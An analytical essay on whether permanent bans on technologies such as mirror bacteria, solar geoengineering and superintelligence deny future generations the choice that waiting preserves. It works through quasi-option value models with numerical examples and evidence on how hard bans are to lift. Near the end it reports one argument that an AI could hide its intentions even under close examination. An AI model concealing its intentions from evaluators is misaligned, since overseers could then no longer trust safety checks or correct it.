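# Do Permanent Technology Bans Deny Future Generations the Option That Waiting Preserves?

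## The case for waiting and the charge against permanent bans

Governments and scientists sometimes restrict a technology because they fear irreversible effects. Some restrictions are temporary and allow time to learn more before anyone decides, while others are permanent. The usual argument for restraint is that waiting preserves a choice that going ahead would destroy. Critics of permanent bans apply the same argument to the bans themselves, saying that people who inherit a ban and are not allowed to act on what they have since learned have also lost the choice.

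Mirror bacteria are a current case. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses one of the two. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would use the opposite form throughout. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) points out that the hopes and the fears both arise because mirror molecules resist natural degradation. That resistance is useful in a drug but alarming in an organism that copies itself. *Mirror Life*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief for the Secretary-General, warns that such an organism could be harder to identify and that natural defences might do less to hold it back. According to BBC Science Focus, the board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing. Laboratories have already made several of the parts, including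 enzymes.

Biologists could keep working until someone makes a mirror cell, or governments could pause the work or ban it permanently. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pushing for a ban, or at least heavy restrictions. An entreaty from a 2025 biotechnology conference opposes creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risks. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which affects how well anyone could respond to an escape.

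### Four courses of action

*Release* means developing or deploying a technology in a way that nobody can later undo. Planting transgenic crops is at least a partial example. According to *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), such crops can cause irreversible losses by making pests more resistant.

A *moratorium* is a prohibition meant to be temporary, with an end date or a scheduled decision about renewal. In 1974 researchers adopted one on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, and they lifted it a year later at a conference in Asilomar, California. A *conditional prohibition* lasts until stated conditions are met. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider one on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), to last until there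 was adequate governance, scientific justification and attention to the risks. A *permanent ban* has no end date and no built-in procedure for lifting it. Tennessee has one on outdoor solar geoengineering.

The three prohibitions appear in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to such proposals, though SRM360 also uses "moratorium" for conditional prohibitions. Prohibitions that expire on a set date are worth distinguishing from conditional ones, which end only if somebody finds that the condition holds and somebody with authority agrees.

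### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting starts from the premise that releasing a technology is irreversible. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model in which the scale of a technology can rise or stay constant but never fall. In practice, irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, but with a different ecology. From here on, however, we assume that release is fully irreversible.

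The next step in the argument is that information will improve. Some of it comes with time alone, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by waiting; their example is a side effect that becomes visible only after long enough. Research adds more. This step fails if nothing could reduce the ignorance, because delay then gains nothing. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, states this limit explicitly.

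Because releasing a technology cannot be undone, postponing its release leaves the decision to people who will know more and can still choose to release or refuse it. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of postponing an irreversible act that comes from being able to learn before deciding. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry.

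The OECD chapter illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it may hold very valuable genetic information or hardly any. Clearing it now yields the crops but can't be undone if the forest turns out to have been valuable. An owner who waits one more period learns what the forest is worth, then keeps a valuable forest or clears a poor one. The chance to learn makes immediate clearing harder to justify, even for an owner who is not especially cautious and simply picks the option with the highest expected value.

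The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the price as a premium that society pays to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. The benefit may go to people other than those who pay. In the 2008 essay, Sunstein suggests that early precautions against climate change might preserve flexibility for future generations.

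What waiting means depends on which act is irreversible, so comparisons with climate policy can confuse matters. There, "wait and learn" usually means delaying emissions cuts while greenhouse gases accumulate, so those who stress irreversibility want to act first and learn afterwards. With a technology that nobody has yet released, holding off is the precaution.

Waiting also causes losses. If a government delays an oil project for five years, Sunstein observes, the oil arrives later than it would have, and that loss is irreversible too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the loss from delay in lives. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain, might remove some of those causes. The argument for waiting therefore gives a reason to postpone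 a technology, though not for ever, and the strength of that reason depends on how much there is to learn and how much would be lost by delaying.

### The charge

The argument assumes that somebody will later be able to act on what people have learned. Bostrom makes this explicit for AI safety tests, whose value as a guide to decisions depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change what they do in response to the results.

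The charge against permanent bans applies the same reasoning to law. The *successors* are the later people and institutions that inherit a ban or a released technology. If they discover that mirror bacteria are harmless and medically valuable but cannot lift the ban, the law still forbids them to use the bacteria. The ban leaves them only one course, as a release would have. It therefore defeats the purpose of anyone who defended it as a way to keep the choice open.

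The forest example contains this result almost word for word. At the start, the owner can clear the forest, preserve it "now and forever", or wait. The last two options look identical in the first period because the trees stand either way. Later, only the owner who waited may clear a forest that proved poor. Because that owner can also keep preserving the forest, waiting never does worse than committing to preservation, and it does better whenever clearing might prove the better use.

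That comparison assumes that the owner chooses well in the second period. An owner who might clear a precious forest because of a botched survey or a persuasive timber company could be better off with no right to clear it at all. Defenders of permanent bans can similarly argue that successors might release something harmful by mistake or under pressure, in which case leaving them the choice would have made things worse.

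Critics have made this charge in several disputes. Under a proposed non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, governments would refuse to fund research and renounce large-scale use. Parson and colleagues objected that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future policy-makers of knowledge and capability (abstract reproduced in Moreno-Cruz 2024). In mirror biology, the researcher Ting Zhu has compared a halt now to banning alternating current before electrification, according to the essay *Mirror Life*. Bostrom lists, among the ways an AI pause could go wrong, a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", so that the benefits of superintelligence never arrive.

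Zhu's analogy is the least persuasive of these, at least for mirror bacteria. Alternating current could kill people, but it could not reproduce, and engineers could correct a mistake about it. The analogy fits mirror drugs much better. Parson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a ban limits what successors will know as well as what they may do. Without research, they may never discover that they have a reason to lift it.

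Sunstein had already conceded in 2006 that sometimes every response to a problem risks irreversible harm, and that regulation can itself cause such harm.

### What "permanent" can mean

An obvious reply is that future generations can repeal a law, but they cannot recall bacteria that have spread through the soil. How strong this reply is depends on what "permanent" means, and people use the word for three rather different situations.

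A ban is sometimes called permanent only because its drafters wrote no end date. Most ordinary statutes are permanent in this sense. Tennessee's legislature, for example, could repeal its ban by an ordinary vote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a recent book for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. The lack of an end date does little by itself to restrict later generations.

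Sometimes a ban is called permanent because it is legally difficult to repeal. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to repeal than it was to adopt. For instance, a legislature might pass a ban by simple majority but require two thirds of its members to repeal it. Later legislators could still repeal the ban, but a minority of them could block repeal.

Sometimes repeal is practically impossible even when the law allows it. The conditions for lifting a prohibition may be so demanding or so vague that nobody can meet them. SRM360 cites germ line gene therapy, which makes changes to human DNA that children inherit, as a case in which a moratorium became a de facto ban in this way. Bostrom argues that a global prohibition strict enough to stop AI development everywhere may also harden into permanent relinquishment. Or those in charge may keep putting off the launch each time the date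 arrives. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who fully intends to go in but balks at the cold water.

The charge that permanent bans deny future generations a choice is strongest when repeal is practically impossible. Whether a ban has an end date does not reliably show how hard it will be to lift. One legislature may keep renewing a temporary moratorium for a century, while another may repeal an open-ended ban within a year.

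### Why the wording does not settle it

A permanent ban denies future generations the option that waiting preserves if nobody will ever be in a position to repeal it. A defender of bans therefore can't dismiss the charge just by pointing out that successors can repeal any law. A critic can't prove the charge from the word "permanent" alone, since the drafters may only have meant that the ban has no set end date.

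The wording of the solar geoengineering proposal does little to settle whether it is a ban or a moratorium. Its proponents write that its duration would remain open to political debate. SRM360 nevertheless classes it as a ban, because they specify no route for lifting it and its core is a mutual assurance never to develop or deploy the technology. One supporter of the proposal, writing in Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, would put it into effect as a moratorium.

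It can also be unclear whether a proposal on superintelligence amounts to a pause or a permanent ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). This conditional prohibition could be brief or last forever, depending on who counts as a scientist for the purpose and what evidence would persuade them. Bostrom grants that permission subject to safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt lasting decades. The word "premature" implies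 that a right time may come, but successors would still need some way to recognise it.

A ban forfeits more of the option that waiting preserves when successors are less likely to find out that a good technology is good, or less likely to lift the ban once they know. The loss may be small or nearly total. Even a ban that forfeits the whole option can be justified if the harm from release would be severe enough and likely enough. Its supporters must then defend it on those grounds and can't also claim that it keeps the choice open.

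Anyone assessing a particular ban has these questions to answer:

1. What are release, waiting and the ban each worth? A simple formal model can compare them, given the good the technology might do, the harm it might do and the chances of each.
2. How hard will the ban be to lift, in law and in practice?
3. Does learning continue while the ban stands? Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some information comes only from scaling a technology up, and a ban may forbid exactly that.
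4. May one generation bind the next at all? The dead-hand objection, the complaint that rules made by past people govern living people who never agreed to them, applies even to a wise ban.
5. Will successors judge the technology better than the people who banned it, or worse?
6. Which terms would keep the decision open without making a mistaken release too easy?

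## Calculate what release, waiting and a ban are each worth

In the forest example, an owner who waits does at least as well as one who commits to permanent preservation. A small model from environmental economics measures the difference and, with a few changes, also gives a value for a permanent ban.

### The two-period model

The model goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's work of the same year. Michael Hanemann worked out how the result relates to the value of information in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) presents the model as a problem about a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, later or never.

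They assume that development is irreversible, that the planner knows what development would bring in the first period but not in the second, and that benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed. Because of the third assumption, the best plan is always to develop either the whole tract or none of it.

The calculation is easiest to do backwards, starting from the second period. If the planner has already developed the land, news about what the wild land was worth can no longer change the decision. Developing at once is therefore worth today's benefit plus the average future benefit, however much anyone learns in between.

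A planner who left the land alone in the first period can still choose to develop or preserve it in the second. If the planner has learned nothing new by then, the best choice is the option with the higher average result. If the planner has full information, they can choose the better option in each case, so the second period is worth the average of those best results.

Full information can't make the planner worse off, because the planner could always ignore it and follow the plan that looked best beforehand. (This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, since the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages.) The gain from having the information is the quasi-option value:

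quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period results of developing and preserving, and E is the average over all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several viruses, so breeders might use it to produce a better crop, but only if its habitat survives. They put the chance of any benefit from preserving the habitat at 25%, and from developing it at 90%. On these partly invented figures, development had an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion and preservation only $0.763 billion, but the quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop at once only if development's immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a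 planner who ignored the possibility of learning would go ahead for any margin.

### When waiting has this extra value

Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher: uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning more.

For waiting to be worth anything, what people learn must also be able to change their decision. Suppose a new drug has an 80% chance of being very useful, a 20% chance of being slightly useful, and no chance of doing harm. More research would show how useful it is, but people would release the drug either way, so they gain nothing by waiting.

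The model also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land. In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann give offshore oil as a possible exception, because a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. If only development can produce the information, that strengthens the case for some development.

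Some of the conclusions also depend on assuming that the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that they need changing when a planner can choose any level of development in between. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, concludes that the case for holding back from irreversible investments holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

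Partial release, where possible, may be better than full release or none. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of technologies such as generative AI when society can learn about the risks over time, and finds that gradual adoption is best. This seems more relevant to AI, which companies can deploy in stages, than to an organism that might multiply after a single escape. The calculations below treat release as all or nothing.

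### The values of release, waiting and an unliftable ban

To apply the model to a technology, we set the value of never having it at zero and measure every other result against that. We then list the ways the technology might turn out. The *expected gain*, G, is the sum over the good cases of probability times benefit. The *expected harm*, H, is the sum over the bad cases of probability times damage. We assume for now that delay causes no loss and that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes.

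Releasing the technology now brings the good cases and the bad ones alike, so it is worth G − H.

Waiting is worth G if successors learn the truth and judge soundly. They then release the technology in the good cases, which together contribute G, and refuse it in the bad cases, which contribute nothing.

A ban that nobody ever lifts is worth 0. Successors may learn exactly what they would have learned by waiting, but the result is the same whatever they learn.

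Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, includes this last figure in a comparison of three ways to value a decision not to go ahead today. A decision-maker may expect to choose again with better information, expect to choose again without it, or consider only acting now or never. Traeger calls the third decision-maker naive because the opportunity will still be there in the next period. But if a ban can never be lifted, the now-or-never calculation is correct.

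With G and H in place of Traeger's symbols, the first of those values is G and the last is 0. The middle one is max(G − H, 0), since successors who have learned nothing would release the technology if G exceeded H and otherwise leave it alone. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to somebody who waits:

quasi-option value = G − max(G − H, 0)

This always equals the smaller of G and H. Release forfeits all of it, because nobody can act on bad news afterwards. So far, the critics of permanent bans are right, because an unliftable ban also forfeits all of it by stopping anyone from acting on good news.

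However, the total losses usually differ. Compared with waiting, the ban loses G because it gives up every good case, while release loses G − (G − H) = H. An unliftable ban is therefore the worse mistake exactly when G exceeds H.

The difference comes from what each course loses beyond the quasi-option value. When G exceeds H, the technology is a good bet even on present evidence, and a ban prevents later generations from ever taking it. Traeger calls the value of being able to take that bet later, even if nothing new is learned, the simple option value. When H exceeds G, release causes the extra loss because it is a bad bet that can't be undone.

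### Two worked examples

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of doing damage of 200, both measured in the same units, such as lives or money. Then G is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and H is 0.5 × 200 = 100.

Now suppose the stakes are the same but the technology looks safer, with an 80% chance of the benefit and a 20% chance of the damage. G rises to 80 and H falls to 40.

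| | 50% chance of success | 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, G | 50 | 80 |
| Expected harm, H | 100 | 40 |
| Value of release now | −50 | 40 |
| Value of waiting | 50 | 80 |
| Value of an unliftable ban | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 50 | 40 |
| Loss from release, against waiting | 100 | 40 |
| Loss from the ban, against waiting | 50 | 80 |

In the first example, a ban is worth 50 less than waiting, and release is worth 100 less. Someone who must choose between a ban and release should choose the ban, even though it gives up all the quasi-option value. In the second example, release is better than a ban. The ban is worth 80 less than waiting, of which 40 is quasi-option value and 40 is the expected value of releasing the technology immediately.

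Waiting is the best course in both cases. It always is when G and H are both above zero and delay itself loses no value, so this ranking can't help anyone decide between particular technologies. The useful result is the size of the two losses.

The two examples differ only in their probabilities, not their stakes. With a benefit of 100 and damage of 200, G equals H when the chance of success is two thirds. Two people could therefore agree about how good or bad a technology might be, and about the value of keeping options open, yet disagree about a ban that can never be lifted because one puts the chance of success at 60% and the other at 75%.

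When the possible damage is much larger than the benefit, even a small chance of harm favours the ban. If the damage were 10,000 and the benefit still 100, release would be worse than a ban once the chance of harm exceeded about 1%. Defenders of bans on catastrophic technologies are usually thinking of a case like this.

### A ban that successors might lift

Few bans are completely unliftable, so zero is the value of an extreme case. A good technology can still get through a ban if two things happen. Successors must find out that it is good, and they must then lift the ban. Call the chance of the first q (the *learning chance*) and the chance of the second, once they know, r (the *lifting chance*). If they never lift a ban on a harmful technology by mistake, the ban is worth:

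q × r × G

Suppose that q is 0.6 and r is 0.5. The chance that a good technology eventually gets released is then 0.3, so in the first example the ban is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. That is better than a ban that can never be lifted, which is worth 0, and far better than release, which is worth −50. But it is 35 less than waiting, so the ban loses 70% of the value that waiting would have preserved.

In the second example, the same ban is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 and immediate release is worth 40, so release is better even though successors might lift the ban. The ban would be better only if q × r were above 0.5. For example, if q and r were each 0.75, their product would be about 0.56 and the ban would be worth 45.

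When G exceeds H, the ban beats release only if q × r is greater than 1 − H/G. When H exceeds G, release has negative value, so even a ban that can never be lifted beats it.

The formula multiplies the two chances, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. For example, a legislature's willingness to repeal is worth little if the ban has stopped the research. The same is true of excellent research when a small minority can block repeal.

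The formula applies the same q and r to every good case, though successors might be more likely to notice a cure for cancer than a slightly cheaper fertiliser, and more willing to change the law for it. If the cases differ much, it is better to multiply each one's contribution to G by its own q and r, then add up the results.

The formula also assumes that successors keep the ban until they learn that the technology is good. In the second example, they would have reason to lift it even without learning anything, because release is worth 40 on the original evidence. If they were willing to do that, the ban would be worth more than 24. But the assumption seems reasonable, because a government that has banned something will probably want new evidence before lifting the ban.

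The risk of wrongful release would lower the value of a ban, since successors might lift a ban on a technology that is in fact harmful. People could make the same mistake after waiting without a ban, so this risk would also reduce the value of waiting to less than G.

### The cost of delay

So far waiting has cost nothing, which is unrealistic for most technologies that anybody wants. Let β (beta) be the share of a technology's value that survives the delay, so that a β of 0.9 means that a tenth of the value is lost. Waiting is then worth βG, and it beats immediate release when:

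H > (1 − β) × G

Waiting is worth it when the expected harm it avoids is greater than the expected gain it gives up. In the first example this holds for any delay, because H is larger than even the full gain G. With a β of 0.9, waiting is worth 45 and release −50. In the second example, waiting is worth 72 and release 40, and waiting remains worth more than release as long as the delay destroys less than half of the technology's value.

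The same factor applies to a ban that successors may lift, so the ban is now worth β × q × r × G. With a β of 0.9, the value of the ban in the first example falls from 15 to 13.5. If successors would take much longer to lift a ban than to decide without one, β should be lower for the ban than for waiting.

The choice between immediate release and an unliftable ban doesn't depend on β, because release is worth G − H and the ban is worth nothing. So a critic who shows that delay loses a lot of value weakens the case for waiting, but doesn't show that an unliftable ban is worse than release.

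Bostrom measures the effect of delaying superintelligence in lives lost. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His models, which include only the interests of people already alive, suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He defers the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but acknowledges that it bears on the final answer. This omission matters especially for permanent bans, because most of the people who would live under one have not been born.

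Waiting can also be dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that pauses development while its existing systems continue to pose a risk. Safety research during the pause gradually reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a month, a 12-month pause adds about as much danger as seven months at the original level. The laboratory has to weigh this added danger against the protection the research provides once development resumes. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds 12 months of exposure at the original level.

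Waiting can also be worth more than G if people use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow for this, so that a bad technology may become a good one while its developers wait. In the first example, suppose that delay causes no loss and that researchers have a one in four chance of making the harmful version as useful as the good one. That adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 to the value of waiting, raising it from 50 to 62.5.

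### Two option values that are easy to confuse

Business economists define option value differently. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed their version in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) for problems such as whether a company should build a factory now or wait to see what happens to prices. It is the difference between the best the company can do if it is free to wait and the best it can do if it must invest now or never.

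Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the Dixit-Pindyck value is equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two are not equivalent. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for somebody who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what somebody gains from being allowed to wait, given both what they learn and what they lose by delaying.

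If delay is free, both come to G − max(G − H, 0), which may be why they are so easy to confuse. They can come apart once delay has a cost. Take the second example again, with a β of 0.9:

- The quasi-option value is 36. Waiting with full learning is worth 72, and waiting without any learning is worth 36 (nine tenths of 40).
- The Dixit-Pindyck value is 32. Waiting is worth 72, but anyone who had to act now or never could have had 40 by releasing at once.

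If the delay destroyed so much value that β fell to 0.4, waiting would be worth only 32, and immediate release would be better. The Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero because nobody would use the freedom to wait. The quasi-option value would still be 16, because somebody who waited anyway would benefit from the information. One of Traeger's own examples works the same way. An investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, and waiting is better only if more than two thirds of the value survives the delay.

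A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that waiting is right. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann criticise the economist A. Myrick Freeman for confusing quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, and that one must still weigh the remaining benefits against the costs. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible act.

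The figures of 50 and 80 in the table already include the quasi-option value, so adding it to the value of waiting would count it twice.

A "now or never" choice about a technology is a choice between immediate release and a ban that can never be lifted. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore what a society loses if it has to make that choice today and picks the better of the two. When β is 0.9, the loss is 45 in the first example, where the society would choose the ban, and 32 in the second, where it would choose release.

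### Irreversible losses on both sides

In the original model, developing the land was the only irreversible act. Later economists recognised that precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a policy to cut pollution often involves unrecoverable costs, such as the cost of scrubbers for a power station. This is a reason to delay the policy, but pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason to adopt it early.

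Pindyck illustrates the conflict with a $2 billion policy that would eliminate a pollutant. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year, and in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy should be adopted now, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and adopting it only if the damage rises to $30, is worth $87 million more.

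Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time. If the pollutant decays more slowly, at 1% a year instead of 2%, adopting the policy now is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the pollutant decays at 2% but the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it after ten years, adopting it now is worth $98 million more than waiting.

The last result is the most relevant to technology bans. It suggests that a precaution is easier to justify when people can undo it cheaply, because adopting it commits them to less. In Pindyck's example, if the government could recover less than 62.5% of the policy's cost, it would never reverse the policy, so its right to do so would be worthless. A right to repeal a technology ban could be worthless for a similar reason, for example if the laboratories have closed and nobody can afford to rebuild them.

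Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, also find that irreversible damage favours more conservation and unrecoverable costs favour less. They argue that when both are present, policy must account for two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

In the 2008 essay, Sunstein uses climate policy to show that irreversibility may "lie on all sides". Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and companies can't recover the money they spend on new equipment. Sunstein still thinks the likely losses from climate change justify large investments in cutting emissions. He bases this on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, and doesn't think that calling a loss "irreversible" is enough to decide the question.

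Some people use the same reasoning against regulation. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that legislators should often wait to see where AI causes problems before they pass laws about it. It borrows the idea of a real option, a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment. The argument works if a bad law would be harder to undo than whatever companies do in the meantime. But if the danger is an irreversible release, leaving companies free to go ahead isn't a way of waiting.

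A more general version of the original model can compare two irreversible courses directly. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider a lake where the irreversible mistake is failing to act, because trout may never return once pollution has gone too far. They calculate what future information would be worth with and without pollution control. The difference is the correction that a simple cost-benefit analysis needs. This correction favours whichever course leaves people better able to use what they learn.

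Information is useless after either immediate release or an unliftable ban, so the correction is zero for both, and choosing between them only requires comparing G with H. Option value therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Only people who are prepared to wait, or to accept a ban that others can lift, can use option value to support their position.

Comparing G with H also assumes that benefits and harms can be measured on a single scale. Sunstein doubts that this captures everything people mean when they call an environmental loss irreversible. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not think of the loss as equivalent to any sum of money. Such a person may refuse to give H a number, but can still use the model to find how large H would have to be to change the answer. In the second example, with its 20% chance of harm, a ban that can never be lifted is better than release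 once the harm exceeds 400, or four times the possible benefit.

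## Estimate how hard the ban will be to lift

In the second worked example, a ban beat immediate release only if q × r was above 0.5, so even a rough estimate of r, the chance that the ban is lifted, can settle the comparison. The estimate needs to specify a period, because successors may be likely to lift a ban within a century but very unlikely to lift it within 20 years.

r can also be estimated as the chance that somebody with the power to propose repeal does so, multiplied by the chance that the proposal then succeeds. If those chances are 40% and 60%, r is 0.24. Legal rules mainly affect whether a proposal succeeds, but politics and public attention matter more to whether anybody makes one.

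### Legal routes out of a ban

| Form of the ban | How successors can lift it | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A majority of the legislature votes for repeal | A majority, or anyone with a veto |
| Treaty with a withdrawal clause | One state gives notice and leaves | No other member, but the treaty still binds those who stay |
| Treaty that needs consensus to amend | No member objects to the change | Any single member |
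| Unamendable constitutional clause | There is no route within the constitution | Not applicable |

A ban in an ordinary statute, such as Tennessee's, is about as easy to lift as a ban can be. Repealing it takes a majority vote, time on the legislative calendar and probably the governor's consent.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, lets a member leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no other member could veto it. If a treaty instead banned mirror bacteria, which could spread across borders, one state could leave, release them and so decide for everybody. An easy withdrawal clause therefore gives the decision to the least cautious member, which increases both r and the risk of wrongful release.

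The Chemical Weapons Convention is much harder to amend, since a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal. If each of 50 members independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to lift a ban, the chance that all 50 agree is only about 8%. With ten members, it would be about 60%. These figures are too pessimistic because real states bargain, but they show how quickly a consensus rule can reduce r even when nearly everyone favours repeal. Members of the Convention can at least withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

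Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect certain basic principles, including the protection of human dignity. If a constitution protected a technology ban in this way, legitimately or not, later generations could lift the ban only by replacing the constitution or persuading a court to reinterpret it.

The legal procedure for repealing a ban is a poor guide on its own to how hard the ban will be to lift. Repealing the US constitutional ban on alcohol required the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, yet Americans did it in 1933, less than 14 years after the ban took effect. Many ordinary statutes have lasted far longer, even though they are legally easier to repeal.

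### How long narrow decisions last

Some laws survive because people still want them, so a count of surviving laws would not show how hard laws are to repeal. To avoid this problem, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing in US state referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which here compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same merits and supporters as one that wins 49.5%. If their fates differ greatly decades later, the likely reason is that one of them passed.

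Narrowly passed policies were 40 percentage points more likely than narrowly failed ones to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later, according to Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt in the first few decades, but after that the gap hardly closed. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in acts of Congress and in referendums abroad, with smaller samples.

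Declining public attention is the explanation that best fits the data. Interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then falls, and few politicians want to reopen an old question. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to like a policy by living with it. Repeal was only slightly rarer in states that require more than a simple majority to pass a referendum, and the estimate was too noisy to support much of a conclusion. These findings suggest that the chance of a repeal attempt, the first part of r, deserves at least as much consideration as the voting rule.

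Roughly a fifth of the narrow winners had gone after a century, but that doesn't mean r is about 0.2. Most of those policies never faced a discovery that showed them to be wrong, whereas r assumes one. News that a banned organism could cure a common disease would revive the kind of attention that old laws lose, and policies that drew more news coverage before the vote also proved less persistent. One in five over a century may be a reasonable starting point for an obscure ban, but it is probably too low for a famous one.

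The study doesn't show that repeal was impossible either. Its data don't distinguish a law that nobody tried to repeal from one that survived a repeal attempt every year, and most of these laws could have been repealed by ordinary means.

Persistence also doesn't show that repeal would have been right. The gap of 40 points implies that, for at least 40% of these policies, a few votes determined whether the policy was in force a century later. In those cases, the same later electorate would have had the policy if the original vote had gone one way and lacked it if the vote had gone the other. Unless that electorate was indifferent, one of those outcomes was not the one it preferred. So, as the Stanford summary concludes, many policies are probably out of line with social welfare. But the method can't identify which laws should have been repealed or which rejected ones should have passed, so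 a critic of a particular ban still has to show that it is mistaken.

### When a temporary pause becomes indefinite

The referendum study covers policies that people chose to adopt, often with no end date. A moratorium is supposed to differ because it ends unless somebody extends it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett doubts that this would make much difference for AI. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end.

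Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite pause into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a pause they meant to be short. Or they could regulate a technology so strictly that nobody can build it, even though building it remains legal. Barnett's example of the third is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity had been roughly flat since 1990. A de facto ban like this may be especially hard to lift, because there is no single law to repeal.

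Barnett mostly argues that the pause would be extended by default. If companies must prove that a system is safe before releasing it, they may fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, may also take over the campaign and keep the pause going.

The pause might also become more dangerous to end. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are illegal, developers could make a sudden leap as soon as the law allowed it. A longer pause would make that leap bigger and give a cautious government more reason to extend the pause again. In that case r falls over time, even if successors know the technology would have been good had they adopted it gradually.

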